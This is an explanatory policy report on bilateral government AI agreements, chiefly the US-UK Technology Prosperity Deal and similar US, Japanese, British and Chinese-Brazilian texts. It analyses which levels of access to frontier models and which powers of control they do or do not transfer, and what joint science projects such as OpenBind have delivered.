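# Bilateral government AI partnerships and the concentration of control over frontier models

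## What a bilateral AI partnership is and what control over a model consists of

A bilateral AI partnership is an agreement between two governments to cooperate on artificial intelligence. It is usually a memorandum of understanding (MOU), a signed statement of what both sides intend to do, and it usually has no legal force. These agreements cover subjects such as joint research, shared computing power, safety tests and data centers. The best-known text is the White House's *Memorandum of Understanding Regarding the Technology Prosperity Deal*, which the United States and the United Kingdom signed in September 2025. Other countries also make such agreements with each other. Australia and the United Kingdom agreed in May 2026 to work together on AI safety and security, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Australia and United Kingdom signed memorandum of understanding* (2026). China and Brazil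 signed a memorandum in July 2025 for a joint center on AI applications, with open-source services among its aims, according to Lingua Sinica's *AI Cooperation Agreement*.

These agreements matter because so few companies make the most capable systems. A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model that matches or exceeds the most capable models of its time, so last year's frontier model may not count as one today. The Center for American Progress, in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, puts OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind clearly in the lead, with Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft and the Chinese firms DeepSeek and Moonshot AI further back. Most countries that want their hospitals or cyber defenders to use a frontier model have to get it from abroad. A partnership may help them get access without changing who makes any of the decisions about the model.

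### Partnerships, treaties, declarations and company deals

The *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969) defines a treaty as a written agreement between states that is governed by international law. A memorandum of understanding (MOU) makes political commitments, so if one side stops cooperating, the other can complain but has no legal claim. In *Treaties* (2026), an answer to a parliamentary question, the minister Baroness Chapman wrote that British ministers treat memoranda "like other expressions of Government policy". The procedure that lets Parliament object to a treaty does not cover them.

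The American rules are similar. According to the Congressional Research Service's *International Agreements and Non-binding Instruments* (2026), the State Department has so far justified every non-binding instrument in its published reports by the president's own constitutional authority to conduct diplomacy. A president can therefore make one without Congress, and presumably a successor can drop it the same way. A 2022 change in the law requires the department to send Congress the texts of instruments likely to affect foreign policy significantly, but not those that rest on the authority of the Defense Department or the intelligence agencies. Two governments could therefore have an arrangement on military or intelligence uses of AI without any public text, so the lack of one is weak evidence that no arrangement exists.

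The US government's explanation for choosing a form with so little force, quoted by the Congressional Research Service, is flexibility. Officials can record a shared understanding with few procedural steps where legal rights are not necessary. Such rights are plainly unnecessary for a joint workshop, but this is less obvious for a country that intends to run public services on the other side's technology.

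Binding law currently offers little help. The only binding international treaty on AI is the Council of Europe's Framework Convention on AI, which opened for signature in September 2024. It covers AI systems in general and does not oblige one country to keep a model available to another. Eight of the jurisdictions covered in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) negotiated or signed the convention, and the paper finds that none of them took on a duty aimed at general-purpose models by doing so.

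Declarations by many countries are another category. The G7's Hiroshima Process produced principles and a code of conduct for developers of advanced AI in October 2023. In February 2025 a reporting framework followed, under which companies publish how their practices compare with the code. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) classes these texts as soft law, meaning standards without legal force. They resemble an MOU in that respect, but a declaration sets out the same principles for everyone who joins, while a bilateral agreement can offer one partner something its neighbors do not get.

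Governments also sign deals directly with AI companies, and journalists can easily confuse these with partnerships between governments. One example is the *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and OpenAI on AI opportunities*, from July 2025. It is as voluntary as most agreements between states, and it includes an exchange of technical information with the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests models for the British government.

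A company owns its model and can supply it. The US government does not own the leading American models, but it can forbid their export. A foreign user therefore needs the company to supply the model and the government not to block its export, and an agreement with one does not bind the other.

### How a frontier model is made and delivered

Production starts with compute, the chips and data centers used to train and run models. A cluster of 100,000 specialized chips costs three to five billion dollars and needs roughly 130 to 180 megawatts of power, according to industry estimates collected in *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026).

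The developer then gathers and cleans a vast collection of text, images and other data. In pre-training, the model processes billions or trillions of examples, and each time it makes a mistake, an algorithm slightly adjusts the strengths of the connections inside it. Those strengths, called weights, are a very long list of numbers that holds everything the model has learned. This stage takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the research on general-purpose AI. In post-training, the developer refines the model, for instance by rewarding useful answers and penalizing harmful ones. Finally, it joins the model to other software, such as filters that block dangerous requests, and offers the system to users. Developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

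Most users never receive the model itself. When a doctor types a question into an app, the text goes over the internet to a data center, where chips use the model's weights to compute an answer and send it back. A firm that builds its own product on the model does much the same through an application programming interface (API), which lets one program send requests to another. The weights stay on servers that the developer or a cloud company runs, so users lose access if the service stops.

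Governments and companies can refuse access at every stage. A government can block the sale of chips, as the United States began to do to China on a large scale in October 2022. A cloud company can decline to rent out its machines. A developer can keep its weights private, and its government can forbid it to send them abroad. A US rule of January 2025 put the weights of the most advanced closed models under export control for the first time, though the Trump administration rescinded it that May, before its main obligations took effect. A government can also act against a running service, as the United States did in June 2026. Woodward and Rogoyski describe this last step as a shift "from controlling things to controlling relationships". A country that cannot buy more chips can still use the ones it has, but losing a hosted service immediately takes away something it was already using.

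### Five levels of access

Access means being able to use, test or run a model, on terms that someone else may set. Researchers have often described it from the developer's side. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, for instance, has a scale that runs from fully closed models, which outsiders cannot access, to models whose weights, data and code anyone may download. For a country that receives access, it is more useful to ask what its people and institutions can do with a model. Five levels cover most of the possibilities.

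1. Ordinary use. People and firms use a released model through an app or an API, as other customers do. Malta shows how wide this can be. Under a deal that OpenAI (2026) announced in May, any citizen who completes a short course on AI gets ChatGPT Plus, the company's paid service, free for a year.

2. Early or less restricted use. Selected organizations, often called trusted partners, get a model before the public does, or get a version with fewer safeguards. Cyber defenders are the usual beneficiaries, because they need a model that will look for security flaws instead of refusing. The terms can be murky even to those inside: RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, an analysis from a British defense think tank, reports complaints from security researchers that they do not understand what kind of access they have.

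3. Pre-release testing. A government body or outside evaluator examines a model before its release. AISI does this in Britain, and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, does it in the United States. The legal footing varies. RUSI contrasts the European Union, whose AI Office has published statutory powers to demand access and run evaluations, with the American executive order of June 2026, which provides for a voluntary government preview of models above a classified threshold.

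4. Running the weights on one's own machines. The weights may be public, in which case the model is called open-weight, or the developer may license them privately. Either way the user no longer needs the developer's servers. Woodward and Rogoyski put the cost of suitable national infrastructure for government and critical services at tens to low hundreds of millions of dollars, far below the cost of competing at the frontier.

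5. A say in training. A country helps decide what a model learns from, which languages it handles well and what it refuses to do. The fullest version would be pooled development, in which several countries train a frontier model together and share control of it. Fine-tuning, or further training of an existing model on local data, is a much weaker version: it changes the country's own copy or customized service and leaves the developer's next model untouched.

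The levels are ordered roughly by how deeply the user gets into the model, and a higher level does not always mean a better model. Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) reported an AISI estimate that the strongest open-weight models were four to seven months behind the best closed ones in cyber capabilities. A ministry that runs its own weights may therefore have a weaker tool than a student with a subscription to a closed model. Access also varies within a country. A country's testing institute may examine a model months before its hospitals can buy it, and the institute's access does not help the hospitals. Any claim that a partnership "gives access" needs to specify the model, the user and the level.

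### Four powers that make up control

Control over a model is the power to decide how it is trained, who may use it, on what terms, and when use ends. Different parties can hold these four powers.

Control over a model starts with the power to train it, since without training there is no model. Whoever has that power chooses the model's data, aims and built-in limits. Woodward and Rogoyski think states that start with little capability can't train frontier models, because the costs keep compounding and these states lack the electricity and researchers.

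The next form of control is the power to decide whether and when to release a finished model. American developers largely held this power themselves until 2026, but they now share it with their government, at least in practice. On June 26, 2026, OpenAI began offering its model GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners and stated that it did so at the government's request. A broad launch was approved in July. The Center for American Progress calls the arrangement a de facto licensing system. That label is debatable, because the think tank is a sharp critic of the administration and the executive order of June 2 disclaims any mandatory licensing. But OpenAI's own statement establishes that a government request delayed the general release.

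The power to set terms covers price, permitted uses, safeguards, monitoring and who counts as trusted. Toh and Jain (2026) point out in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* that a developer that hosts its model can monitor how people use it, limit how much they use it and change its safeguards from one day to the next. Governments also set terms. The United Arab Emirates accepted American export conditions and limits on its cooperation with China in exchange for closer ties to American AI.

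The last form of control is the power to withdraw access. According to Woodward and Rogoyski, a government order can end access to a hosted model without notice, and the customer's contract usually provides no remedy because the supplier is obeying the law rather than failing to perform. Toh and Jain argue that a developer that publishes a model's weights loses all control over the copies others have downloaded, and cannot monitor, update or revoke them. They warn that this allows misuse, and therefore propose keeping frontier weights off the public internet. But it also makes published weights attractive to a country worried about being cut off. Such a country is protected only for the versions it has already downloaded, since the developer can still decide not to publish the next one.

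Every state can restrict or ban foreign models on its own territory, which gives it something to bargain with, particularly if its market is large. But it cannot use this power to keep a model running.

### Two test cases

Suppose every hospital in a country uses a foreign model to summarize patient records and draft letters. The country has very wide access to the model, but it did not train it, had no part in its release, accepted the supplier's terms and cannot prevent its withdrawal. Governments already use foreign models on a smaller scale. Consult, a tool in the British civil service's AI assistant Humphrey, used OpenAI's GPT-4o to sort public responses to consultations, a job that takes officials weeks, according to the UK government's *OpenAI to expand UK office and work with government departments*. If that model were withdrawn, officials could go back to reading the responses themselves.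 A hospital that had reorganized its staff around such a tool might find it much harder to go back.

Woodward and Rogoyski grant that growing foreign sales make a cut-off commercially unattractive to the supplier, but they add that a government's order can override the company's preference. Wide use therefore makes withdrawal more harmful to both sides without giving the user any right to prevent it. Access and control can also move in different directions. If fifty countries copied Malta, many more people would have access, but the same few companies and governments would hold the four powers. Concentration, the degree to which access or control lies with few holders, therefore needs to be measured separately for each.

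A country that hosts a foreign company's data center has the building, the land and the power supply, and could in principle send in its police, but it may not have the model. The company may keep its best weights elsewhere. If it keeps them in the host country, its own staff may be the only people who can use or copy them, and the company is still bound by the law of its home country. The Emirates come close to this case. OpenAI's deal there pairs free ChatGPT Plus for citizens with a one-gigawatt data center in Abu Dhabi, according to the Miami Herald. Woodward and Rogoyski conclude that in the Emirates the chips, much of the hardware expertise and the legal exposure remain American.

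Hosting still gives a government some leverage that the country with the hospitals lacks, because the host can cut the electricity to a gigawatt of computing. If the host also reserves some of the machines for itself and runs open-weight models on them, it reaches the fourth level of access and holds the power to withdraw those copies. How much control the host has depends on the contract and the location of the weights.

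The same questions apply to any agreement between two governments. Does it give the partner country a higher level of access, and if so, to which models and for which users? Does it transfer to that country any of the power to train, release, set terms for or withdraw a model?

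## What the agreements say they are for

The US-UK Technology Prosperity Deal is a good example for examining those two questions because its full text is public and later American deals closely resemble it. President Trump and Prime Minister Keir Starmer signed it at Chequers, the prime minister's country residence, on September 18, 2025. It covers AI, civil nuclear energy, fusion and quantum technology, with shorter passages on topics such as 6G networks and research security.

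### The AI clauses of the US-UK memorandum

Lentini and Adam (2025), in *The US-UK Technology Prosperity Deal*, count 27 commitments in the memorandum, eight of them on AI. They wrote for BritishAmerican Business, a transatlantic business group that welcomes the deal. The term "commitments" is stronger than the wording of the text on the White House site, in which the two governments only "intend" to do things.

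The longest AI clause is about joint research. Science agencies from both countries, including the US Department of Energy and UK Research and Innovation, intend to set up "flagship" programs and to develop models and datasets for biotechnology, precision medicine and fusion energy. Under a separate clause, NASA and the UK Space Agency would develop models for exploring the Moon and Mars. These clauses come closest to the fifth level of access, a say in training, but the models are specialized scientific tools. A British laboratory that helped to train a model of plasma in a fusion reactor might well control its own copy, which could be very valuable, but the laboratory would gain no say over the general-purpose models that hospitals and ministries use. Lentini and Adam say the deal includes commitments to "co-develop frontier AI models", but nothing in the text goes that far.

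The same clause covers researchers' access to compute. The agencies intend to allocate computing time "via existing peered processes" through two public programs, the US National AI Research Resource and the UK AI Research Resource. The quoted phrase apparently refers to the review procedures that already decide which projects get computing time. More compute could also widen access to models, since university groups could use it to run open-weight models. But the governments don't specify how many chips or hours they will provide, and they could follow the memorandum without changing the existing procedures.

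The plan for new scientific datasets is similarly loose. Researchers who study a rare disease would gain a lot from pooling patient data across countries, because each country has few patients. But Lentini and Adam point out that the memorandum does not cover data governance or moving data across borders, and they expect this omission to make several of its aims harder to reach.

In another clause, the governments say they intend to promote American and British AI exports that offer "the full stack of chips, data centers, and models", meaning everything a customer needs to run AI. Most of the models in such a package would be American, however, and their suppliers would keep all four powers of control. The clause does not oblige the United States to keep supplying Britain.

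The governments also intend to advance "pro-innovation" AI policy and to support the adoption of AI led by their two countries. Lentini and Adam report that some of their members think British AI policy risks stifling innovation, and they see the clause as an opening for more lenient rules. American officials and companies can cite the signed text when they object to a British law, though the clause is too vague to force Britain to change it.

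The last AI clause concerns the two testing bodies, CAISI and AISI. They are to work towards best practices in measurement and standards, improve understanding of "the most advanced model capabilities" and exchange staff. The clause covers pre-release testing or something close to it, but neither government commits to showing the other a model before release. The two bodies had already agreed in April 2024 to develop tests together, and the US National Science Foundation and UK Research and Innovation had a 2023 agreement on joint research. Lentini and Adam therefore ask what the new memorandum adds.

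Two other clauses, on secure infrastructure and worker training, are too general to affect the answer. The memorandum gives Britain no specified level of access to any frontier model and none of the four powers of control.

### No obligations, no money and a condition

In the final part of the memorandum, the two governments exclude any legally binding obligation and any commitment to spend money, so even a stronger promise would be hard to rely on. Each agency would have to pay for any "joint funding opportunities" from its own budget. Technology companies announced investments in Britain at the same time, worth £31 billion by one official count, but those were the companies' own pledges, and some companies have since abandoned theirs.

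Cooperation is also to take place within each country's existing law, which in the United States includes export controls. Even if the memorandum had included a provision on British access to American models, a Commerce Department order would still have overridden that provision.

Either government can leave by giving written notice. If they cannot agree on an end date, cooperation stops 180 days after the notice. These terms cover only cooperation under the memorandum, so they give British users of American models no notice period.

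Governments sometimes present these agreements as firmer than they are. The White House's *President Trump Signs Technology Prosperity Deal with United Kingdom* says the deal "establishes" a flagship research program and "commits" Britain to end its use of Russian nuclear fuel by the end of 2028. The memorandum lists both among the areas where the governments expect or intend to collaborate.

The memorandum's most unusual provision is that it becomes operative only "alongside substantive progress" in carrying out the Economic Prosperity Deal, a trade deal the two countries reached on May 8, 2025. Under that deal, most British goods faced an extra American tariff of 10%, but Britain got lower tariffs on cars and aircraft parts than Washington had first announced. Both countries also widened access for farm products. The governments did not define "substantive progress" or name anyone to judge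 it.

The timetable depends on the same condition. Once the memorandum becomes operative, a working group of ministers is to meet within six months, and formal reviews are to follow every year. Lentini and Adam expected the ministers to meet by mid-March 2026, six months after the signing, but the text does not support that date. A government unhappy about trade could delay the whole program without giving notice of withdrawal or departing from anything it had signed.

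### The trade dispute and the partial return to talks

The deal ran into trouble within three months. Kirkwood (2026), in *The UK-US Tech Deal Exposes the Limits of Britain's AI Ambitions*, links the breakdown to online safety regulation, the Digital Services Tax and British restrictions on American farm products, citing a New York Times report of December 13, 2025. None of these disputes concerns how the two countries should share AI.

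The tax takes 2% of the revenue that search engines, social media services and online marketplaces earn from British users. It applies only to companies with more than £500 million in such revenue worldwide and £25 million from Britain. The British government introduced the tax because it thought these companies' profits were being taxed in the wrong place. The US government has argued since 2020 that the tax discriminates against American firms such as Google and Amazon, and later threatened 100% tariffs on countries that introduce digital taxes. Kirkwood thinks the Online Safety Act may be even more contentious for the Trump administration.

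Talks restarted in February 2026, according to a Financial Times report that Kirkwood cites, but the two sides still could not agree on the tax and the online safety rules. In August, Andy Burnham's new government was reportedly willing to "discuss" the tax. According to Politico, the government planned to replace the tax with an international solution once one existed, rather than simply scrap it. In September, campaigners urged Burnham not to trade the tax away. In late October, Kirkwood judged that the revival was still partial and the deal's future uncertain.

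The suspension probably did Britain less harm than the tariffs Washington could impose, because the memorandum had promised no money and no models. But British researchers who wanted closer cooperation on cancer or fusion had to wait on an argument about food standards and taxes. They had no influence over that argument, and their ministers could end it only by giving something up elsewhere.

### How other agreements compare

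The United States signed similar deals with Japan on October 28, 2025, and with South Korea a day later. The US-Japan deal, set out in full in the Cabinet Office of Japan's *Memorandum of Cooperation Regarding the Technology Prosperity Deal* (2025), took effect on signature, with no condition about trade. This suggests that the condition in the British deal was specific to those negotiations and not standard American practice.

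Thirty-five countries and regions signed the *Joint Statement on AI Opportunity Partnership*, published by the Ministry of Foreign Affairs of Japan, at a summit in Washington on June 25 and 26, 2026, according to the ministry's press release, *Participation of Senior Deputy Minister AKAHORI in the second "Pax Silica Summit"* (2026). Pax Silica is an American-led initiative to secure the supply chains behind AI, from minerals to chips. The statement has no date or list of signatories, so it could be mistaken for a bilateral agreement, especially since India and the United States had signed a bilateral statement under the same name in February, as News On AIR's *MEA calls Pax Silica Declaration and India-US AI Opportunity Partnership a milestone* (2026) reported.

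The table compares these texts with two recent British agreements, an agreement between Japan and India, and the memorandum between China and Brazil. "None" means that the published text or official summary contains no such term. "Not reported" is a weaker claim, because a fuller document may contain one.

| Agreement | Stated goals | Level of access promised | Power of control transferred | Money | Legal force | Exit terms |
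|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US-UK Technology Prosperity Deal, September 2025 | Joint science, infrastructure, AI exports, standards | No model access; research compute through existing programs | None | None | Non-binding | Written notice; 180 days if no date agreed |
| US-Japan Technology Prosperity Deal, October 2025 | AI exports, technology protection, joint science, standards | None | None | None | Non-binding | Written notice; 180 days if no date agreed |
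| US-South Korea Technology Prosperity Deal, October 2025 | AI exports, technology protection, fewer burdens on technology companies | None | None | None | Non-binding | Not reported |
| AI Opportunity Partnership, 35 signatories, June 2026 | Light regulation, supply chains, private investment | No model access; wider access to compute as an aim | None | None | Political statement | None |
| UK-Canada AI security partnership, renewed October 2026 | Security standards, information sharing, technical exchanges | None; coordinated evaluations to be explored | None | None | Not stated | None |
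| UK-US defense AI partnership, September 2026 | Compatible military AI, protection of infrastructure | Not reported | Not reported | No spending commitment published | Not reported | Not reported |
| Japan-India joint statement on AI, July 2026 | Diversified supply chains, inclusive AI, regular dialogue | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported | Political statement | Not reported |
| China-Brazil memorandum, July 2025 | Joint center on AI applications, open-source services | Possibly open-weight models | Not reported | Not reported | Memorandum | Not reported |

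The agreements differ much more in their goals than in what they give the partner. The American deals combine selling technology with protecting it. Japan and the United States intend to promote exports of the whole AI stack from both countries and to support an AI "ecosystem" that they lead jointly. They also intend to enforce their existing protection measures rigorously and to strengthen those on sensitive technologies. The text does not list these measures, but they probably include export controls. If so, Japan would help sell AI to some customers and keep it from others, without gaining a vote on which ones Washington excludes.

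The Korean deal has the same pairing. Digital Watch's *Alliance science pact lifts US–Korea cooperation on AI, quantum, 6G, and space* mentions trusted exports, datasets prepared for AI and "enforcement of compute protection". According to the White House's *The United States Signs Technology Prosperity Deals with Japan and Korea* (2025), Washington will also work with Korean officials to reduce burdens on technology companies and digital platforms, particularly barriers to new ways of hosting data. Korea therefore agreed to discuss regulating foreign technology on its own territory more lightly, which would reduce its control over that technology.

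The 35 signatories of the AI Opportunity Partnership similarly backed "pro-innovation" regulation. They also hope to widen access to compute and to advance both open and closed models. The text's verbs, "seek", "endeavor" and "aspire", are even softer than those in the bilateral deals. MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026) therefore overstates the text when it says that nations "commit" to growth over strict rules.

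Britain's renewed partnership with Canada focuses more on knowledge of AI risks than on products. The UK Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026) sets out three goals. The governments will work on compatible security standards. They will share more information, with sensitive reports going through the channels of the Five Eyes, their intelligence alliance with the United States, Australia and New Zealand. Their AI institutes will regularly share what they learn about what frontier models can do and how to test them, while "exploring" staff exchanges and coordinated evaluations. A partner's findings could be very useful to a country whose own institute cannot examine every model. For example, they would help Canada decide whether to let its hospitals use a model. Neither government owns the leading models, so they can exchange mainly expertise and test results.

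The UK-US defense partnership moves from research and testing to use by armed forces. It links Britain's Rapid AI Delivery Taskforce, which the Ministry of Defence set up with £100 million, to the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office. *Burnham and Trump strike UK-US defence AI deal* (Koopman, 2026) reports that the two will try to speed up the deployment of "trusted, interoperable" AI and autonomous systems, partly to protect airspace and sea lanes. Allies need interoperable systems, which can exchange information and operate together. A shared technical standard would make that possible with equipment from either country. If the two forces achieved interoperability by buying the same American systems, British dependence would grow. The announcement does not settle which route they will take. As of late September, the British government had published no detailed timetable,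 spending commitment or project list, according to Business Quarter's *UK-US AI partnership targets critical infrastructure* (2026).

Countries without a leading AI industry on the American scale describe their agreements differently. The Week (2026) reported that Japan and India adopted their joint statement on July 2, 2026, and agreed to hold regular strategic dialogues on AI. In the text from the Ministry of Foreign Affairs of Japan, the two leaders call for "resilient, diversified, and trustworthy AI supply chains". The motive was plainer in February, when Jiji Press' *Japan, India to Sign MOU on AI Cooperation* (2026) reported that the two countries planned a memorandum on domestic AI development and wanted to reduce their reliance on the United States and China. They also planned to support each other's AI companies and expand internships at those companies.

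Other pairs share the concern. AI Governance Tracker's *Canada-Germany Joint Declaration of Intent on Artificial Intelligence* reports that the declaration, signed in February 2026, refers to "secure, resilient and sovereign AI capabilities". In an April statement, Japan and France asked their companies to work together on a wider variety of models, especially multilingual ones, according to a summary by the Ministry of Foreign Affairs of Japan (2026). Within nine months, Japan agreed to promote an AI ecosystem led by itself and the United States, and agreed with France and India to diversify. These commitments are compatible because none of the agreements requires Japan to buy from anyone. A government that is unsure of its main supplier also has good reason to keep talking to several partners.

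The China-Brazil memorandum is the hardest to classify because less is known about its terms. It mentions open-source services, which could amount to the fourth level of access if they include model weights. But countries can get published weights without an agreement, so the memorandum would add something only if it provided help with running or adapting the models.

### What a text can and cannot show

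None of the eight agreements has a published clause that transfers any control over a frontier model. This is fairly strong evidence that the partners did not win an enforceable right, because a minister who had secured guaranteed access to American models would have strong reason to announce it, and a secret promise in a non-binding document would be hard to enforce.

An agreement's legal form is a poor guide to how governments behave. South Korea has a separate memorandum with the United States on $350 billion of investment. The United States selects the projects, South Korea provides the money, and once a project breaks even, 90% of the returns go to the United States. In exchange, South Korea gets some tariff relief. The Korea Economic Institute's *Understanding the $350 Billion MOU Putting Seoul Under Pressure* (2026) notes that the memorandum is not a treaty and that the threat of tariffs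 enforces it. An agreement without legal force can therefore bind the weaker party quite tightly if the stronger one has another means of pressure. The British dispute over the digital tax is somewhat similar, though smaller in scale.

An agreement's published text may also not show the work that follows it. Lentini and Adam had heard that the American and British governments shared some implementation guides internally, and they called for them to be published. South Korea and the United States agreed in February 2026 to form a working group for their deal, according to MLex's *South Korea, US form working group to implement AI, tech deal* (2026). Funding can also come in a separate agreement. Japan and the United States announced in June 2026 that each would put $500 million over five years into joint AI-driven science, according to Kaohoon International's *Japan Joins US' Genesis Mission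 in $1 Billion AI-Powered Technology Pact*. Their earlier memorandum committed no funds, so judging it on that basis would have underestimated what followed, although the memorandum may not have caused the later pact.

The agreements list intentions, which may not become projects. Cole Donovan, a former White House and State Department science official, said in *US Signs Tech Deals with Japan and South Korea* (McKenzie, 2025) that the deals could lead to significant collaboration with enough support, but that tangible results might take years because new projects may need full review on both sides. The State Department had also closed the office that negotiated and oversaw thousands of scientific cooperation agreements, which matters because a program with no budget of its own depends heavily on officials who have time to organize it.

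### Shared leadership or reliance on American suppliers

The signatories present these deals as partnerships between countries with complementary strengths. In the preamble to the US-UK memorandum, the two governments refer to their record of joint research and their aim to strengthen their "strategic leadership" in science and technology. Lentini and Adam see opportunities for companies in both countries, including research funding and computing time for smaller British firms. The Asia Business Daily (2025) described the Korean deal as groundwork for a "technological alliance" and said it had eased much of the concern that arose in Korea after the United States designated the country as sensitive.

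Critics see the agreements as a sales strategy. Kirkwood asks what Britain has to gain, and whether it will give up the power to regulate technology companies in return for closer ties with Washington. Koopman raises Britain's reliance on American technology for increasingly sensitive military work. Critics can cite Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser who signed the Japanese and Korean deals. He said of the British deal that the United States was "exporting its world-class tech stack". In Tokyo he rejected global governance of AI and said Washington wanted bilateral agreements as the foundation instead.

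The text alone does not prove the critics right. Britain did not agree to buy American models, avoid other suppliers or give up building its own models, and it can leave. If the deal ties Britain to American suppliers, it does so indirectly, through the contracts and data centers that officials encourage around it and the concessions that the US government obtains in the trade talks. But the claim of shared leadership has less support for frontier models. The two countries' scientists could lead a fusion project together, and their ministers could set its priorities, but no comparable body would give a British minister a say over the release or withdrawal of an American model.

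Bean's *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica* is more sympathetic to the American approach. It describes a hub-and-spoke model in which the United States makes a separate arrangement with each partner. This lets it draw on what each does best, such as supplying minerals or manufacturing chips. Bean argues that even the United States cannot secure the whole supply chain alone. That gives partners some value to Washington. He also warns that the effort will suffer if partners do not see clear benefits, and he finds few tangible results so far.

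The partners had reason to wonder about those benefits when they signed the AI Opportunity Partnership in June 2026, because a US Commerce Department order had just forced Anthropic to shut foreign nationals out of its two newest models. Jacob Helberg, the American official who hosted the summit, told the delegates that governments should not approach AI "primarily through the lens of restriction". When The National asked about the apparent conflict for *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint* (2026), a State Department representative replied that American technological dominance and the protection of critical technologies "are not mutually exclusive", and that Pax Silica is based on that understanding.

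## Joint work for public benefit and what it has delivered

Several of the agreements promise joint science and better public services, which could benefit even partner countries that get no guaranteed access to frontier models. Scientists can pool data, for example on how drugs attach to proteins or how hot gas behaves inside a fusion machine. Governments can give each other's researchers time on public supercomputers. Laboratories can jointly train specialized models for medicine, fusion or space missions. Officials can adopt AI tools for tasks such as handling planning applications, though the tools usually come from a company rather than the other government.

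Announcements about such work tend to mix money promised, money spent and benefits measured, which makes its achievements easy to overestimate. A minister can announce a sum on the day of a summit, but finding out whether patients recovered sooner takes years and requires a comparison with what would have happened anyway.

### OpenBind, from announcement to published model

OpenBind is a consortium that produces open data for drug discovery. The University of Oxford founded it with Diamond Light Source, Britain's national synchrotron, which produces very intense X-rays. Its members include scientists from Columbia University in New York, according to pharmaphorum's *OpenBind unveils its first AI model for drug discovery*. Neither the British nor the American government seems to have presented OpenBind as part of the Technology Prosperity Deal, but it combines British public money with American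 scientists and has already published a result.

Most drugs work by attaching to a protein, either in the body or in a virus. AI now predicts the shapes of proteins very well, but it is less good at predicting which molecules will attach to them and how strongly, largely because it has little experimental data to learn from. OpenBind set out in 2025 to fill this gap by producing, over five years, more than 500,000 structures of proteins with molecules attached. Diamond Light Source's *Diamond will host a pioneering AI-driven drug discovery consortium* describes this as twenty times what scientists had collected in the previous fifty years.

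The British government's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology supported the first phase, in which the team built a production line that starts with automated equipment making candidate molecules. Researchers combine these with crystals of the protein, and Diamond's X-rays show where each molecule sits. The team also measures how tightly the molecules bind and formats the results for machine learning. The first structures drew on earlier research by ASAP Discovery, an antiviral consortium, according to Rosetta Commons' *OpenBind releases initial structure and affinity dataset for structure-based machine learning* (2026). The computing power came from Isambard-AI, Britain's most powerful AI supercomputer, according to Labmate Online's *OpenBind releases first open AI-ready dataset to accelerate drug discovery*.

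The consortium published its first data and a model in May 2026, according to the University of Oxford's *OpenBind releases first open dataset and AI model for drug discovery* (2026). The dataset has detailed X-ray images of 699 compounds attached to a protein from EV-A71, a virus that causes hand, foot and mouth disease. For 601 of them, it also includes how strongly they attach, which makes it one of the largest public datasets on a single protein target, according to the university. In Diamond Light Source's *OpenBind’s first data and model release marks a milestone*, the consortium reports 800 high-quality measurements in seven months, whereas datasets of that size have often taken years.

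The model, OpenBind-0, uses the design of an open model, OpenFold3. The team added a step that steers the predictions toward physically possible arrangements of atoms. According to Tamarind Bio's *Use OpenBind Online*, the training data, code, weights and training recipes are all public under the Apache 2.0 license, which lets anyone use, change or sell the work. A university in Brazil could therefore keep running its own copy, whatever the consortium or the British or US government later decided. Researchers who prefer not to run the model themselves can pay a company such as Tamarind Bio to run it for them.

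The first release of 699 structures is about 0.14% of the 500,000 that OpenBind aims to produce in five years. To reach that target, it would have to average 100,000 structures a year, or 699 every two and a half days. OpenBind spent part of its first seven months setting up equipment, so its pace should rise, but it would have to rise many times over. The first data also cover only one protein, and a model may learn less from hundreds of molecules on one target than from the same number spread over many. It is far too early for any patient to have benefited. So far the project has delivered a working method, an open dataset and a model that nobody can withdraw, all useful to laboratories that had no part in making them.

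### The research programs of the US-UK deal

The British government promised much more from the Technology Prosperity Deal. In *US-UK pact will boost advances in drug discovery*, it suggested that millions of patients could get life-saving treatments faster. It planned to use existing health datasets such as UK Biobank, and the White House added automated laboratories. American health agencies, including the National Institutes of Health, were to hold joint funding calls with their British counterparts, according to Verdict's *US-UK Technology Prosperity Deal*.

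In October 2025 a British member of Parliament asked how much the research projects of the following twelve months would be worth. The minister Kanishka Narayan replied in writing that officials were still "scoping out" the work with their American counterparts and that it was too early to give a value, as recorded in Parallel Parliament's *Research* (2025). In December the trade dispute halted the deal, and Kratsios made "substantial progress" in the trade talks a condition for resuming it, according to Free Malaysia Today's *UK looks to restart cooperation after US suspends tech deal* (2025).

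In April 2026, Narayan was asked about the working group of ministers that was supposed to oversee the program. He wrote that the two sides were discussing "future governance and delivery timelines", according to Parallel Parliament's *Trade Agreements* (2026). When asked again in June, the government mentioned only continuing ministerial discussions, according to the UK Parliament's *Trade Agreements* (2026). A minister who could have named the group's members would probably have done so. The flagship health research therefore most likely had no joint oversight nine months after the signing, and ministers had no results to report when members of Parliament asked about progress.

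Work on space and fusion moved a little further. The UK Space Agency reported an agreement with NASA under the deal to develop AI models for future exploration missions. This is more definite than a discussion between ministers, though it is still an agreement to develop models rather than a finished model.

In fusion, the UK Atomic Energy Authority and the US Department of Energy's Princeton Plasma Physics Laboratory signed a memorandum in June 2026 and a declaration that September. In the declaration, they agreed to "explore linking" their computers, the British SUNRISE and the American STELLAR-AI platform, which is less definite than the Authority's headline, *UK and US fusion supercomputers to be linked across Atlantic* (2026).

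Each laboratory has a spherical tokamak, a compact machine that holds extremely hot gas in place with magnets. A model trained on data from only one machine may predict poorly what will happen in another, which is a serious problem for engineers designing a power plant that has not been built. Training on data from both machines should help the model learn the physics they share instead of the quirks of one. The laboratories also hope to build digital twins, detailed virtual copies of the machines, so that researchers can test changes in software before risking them in an experiment.

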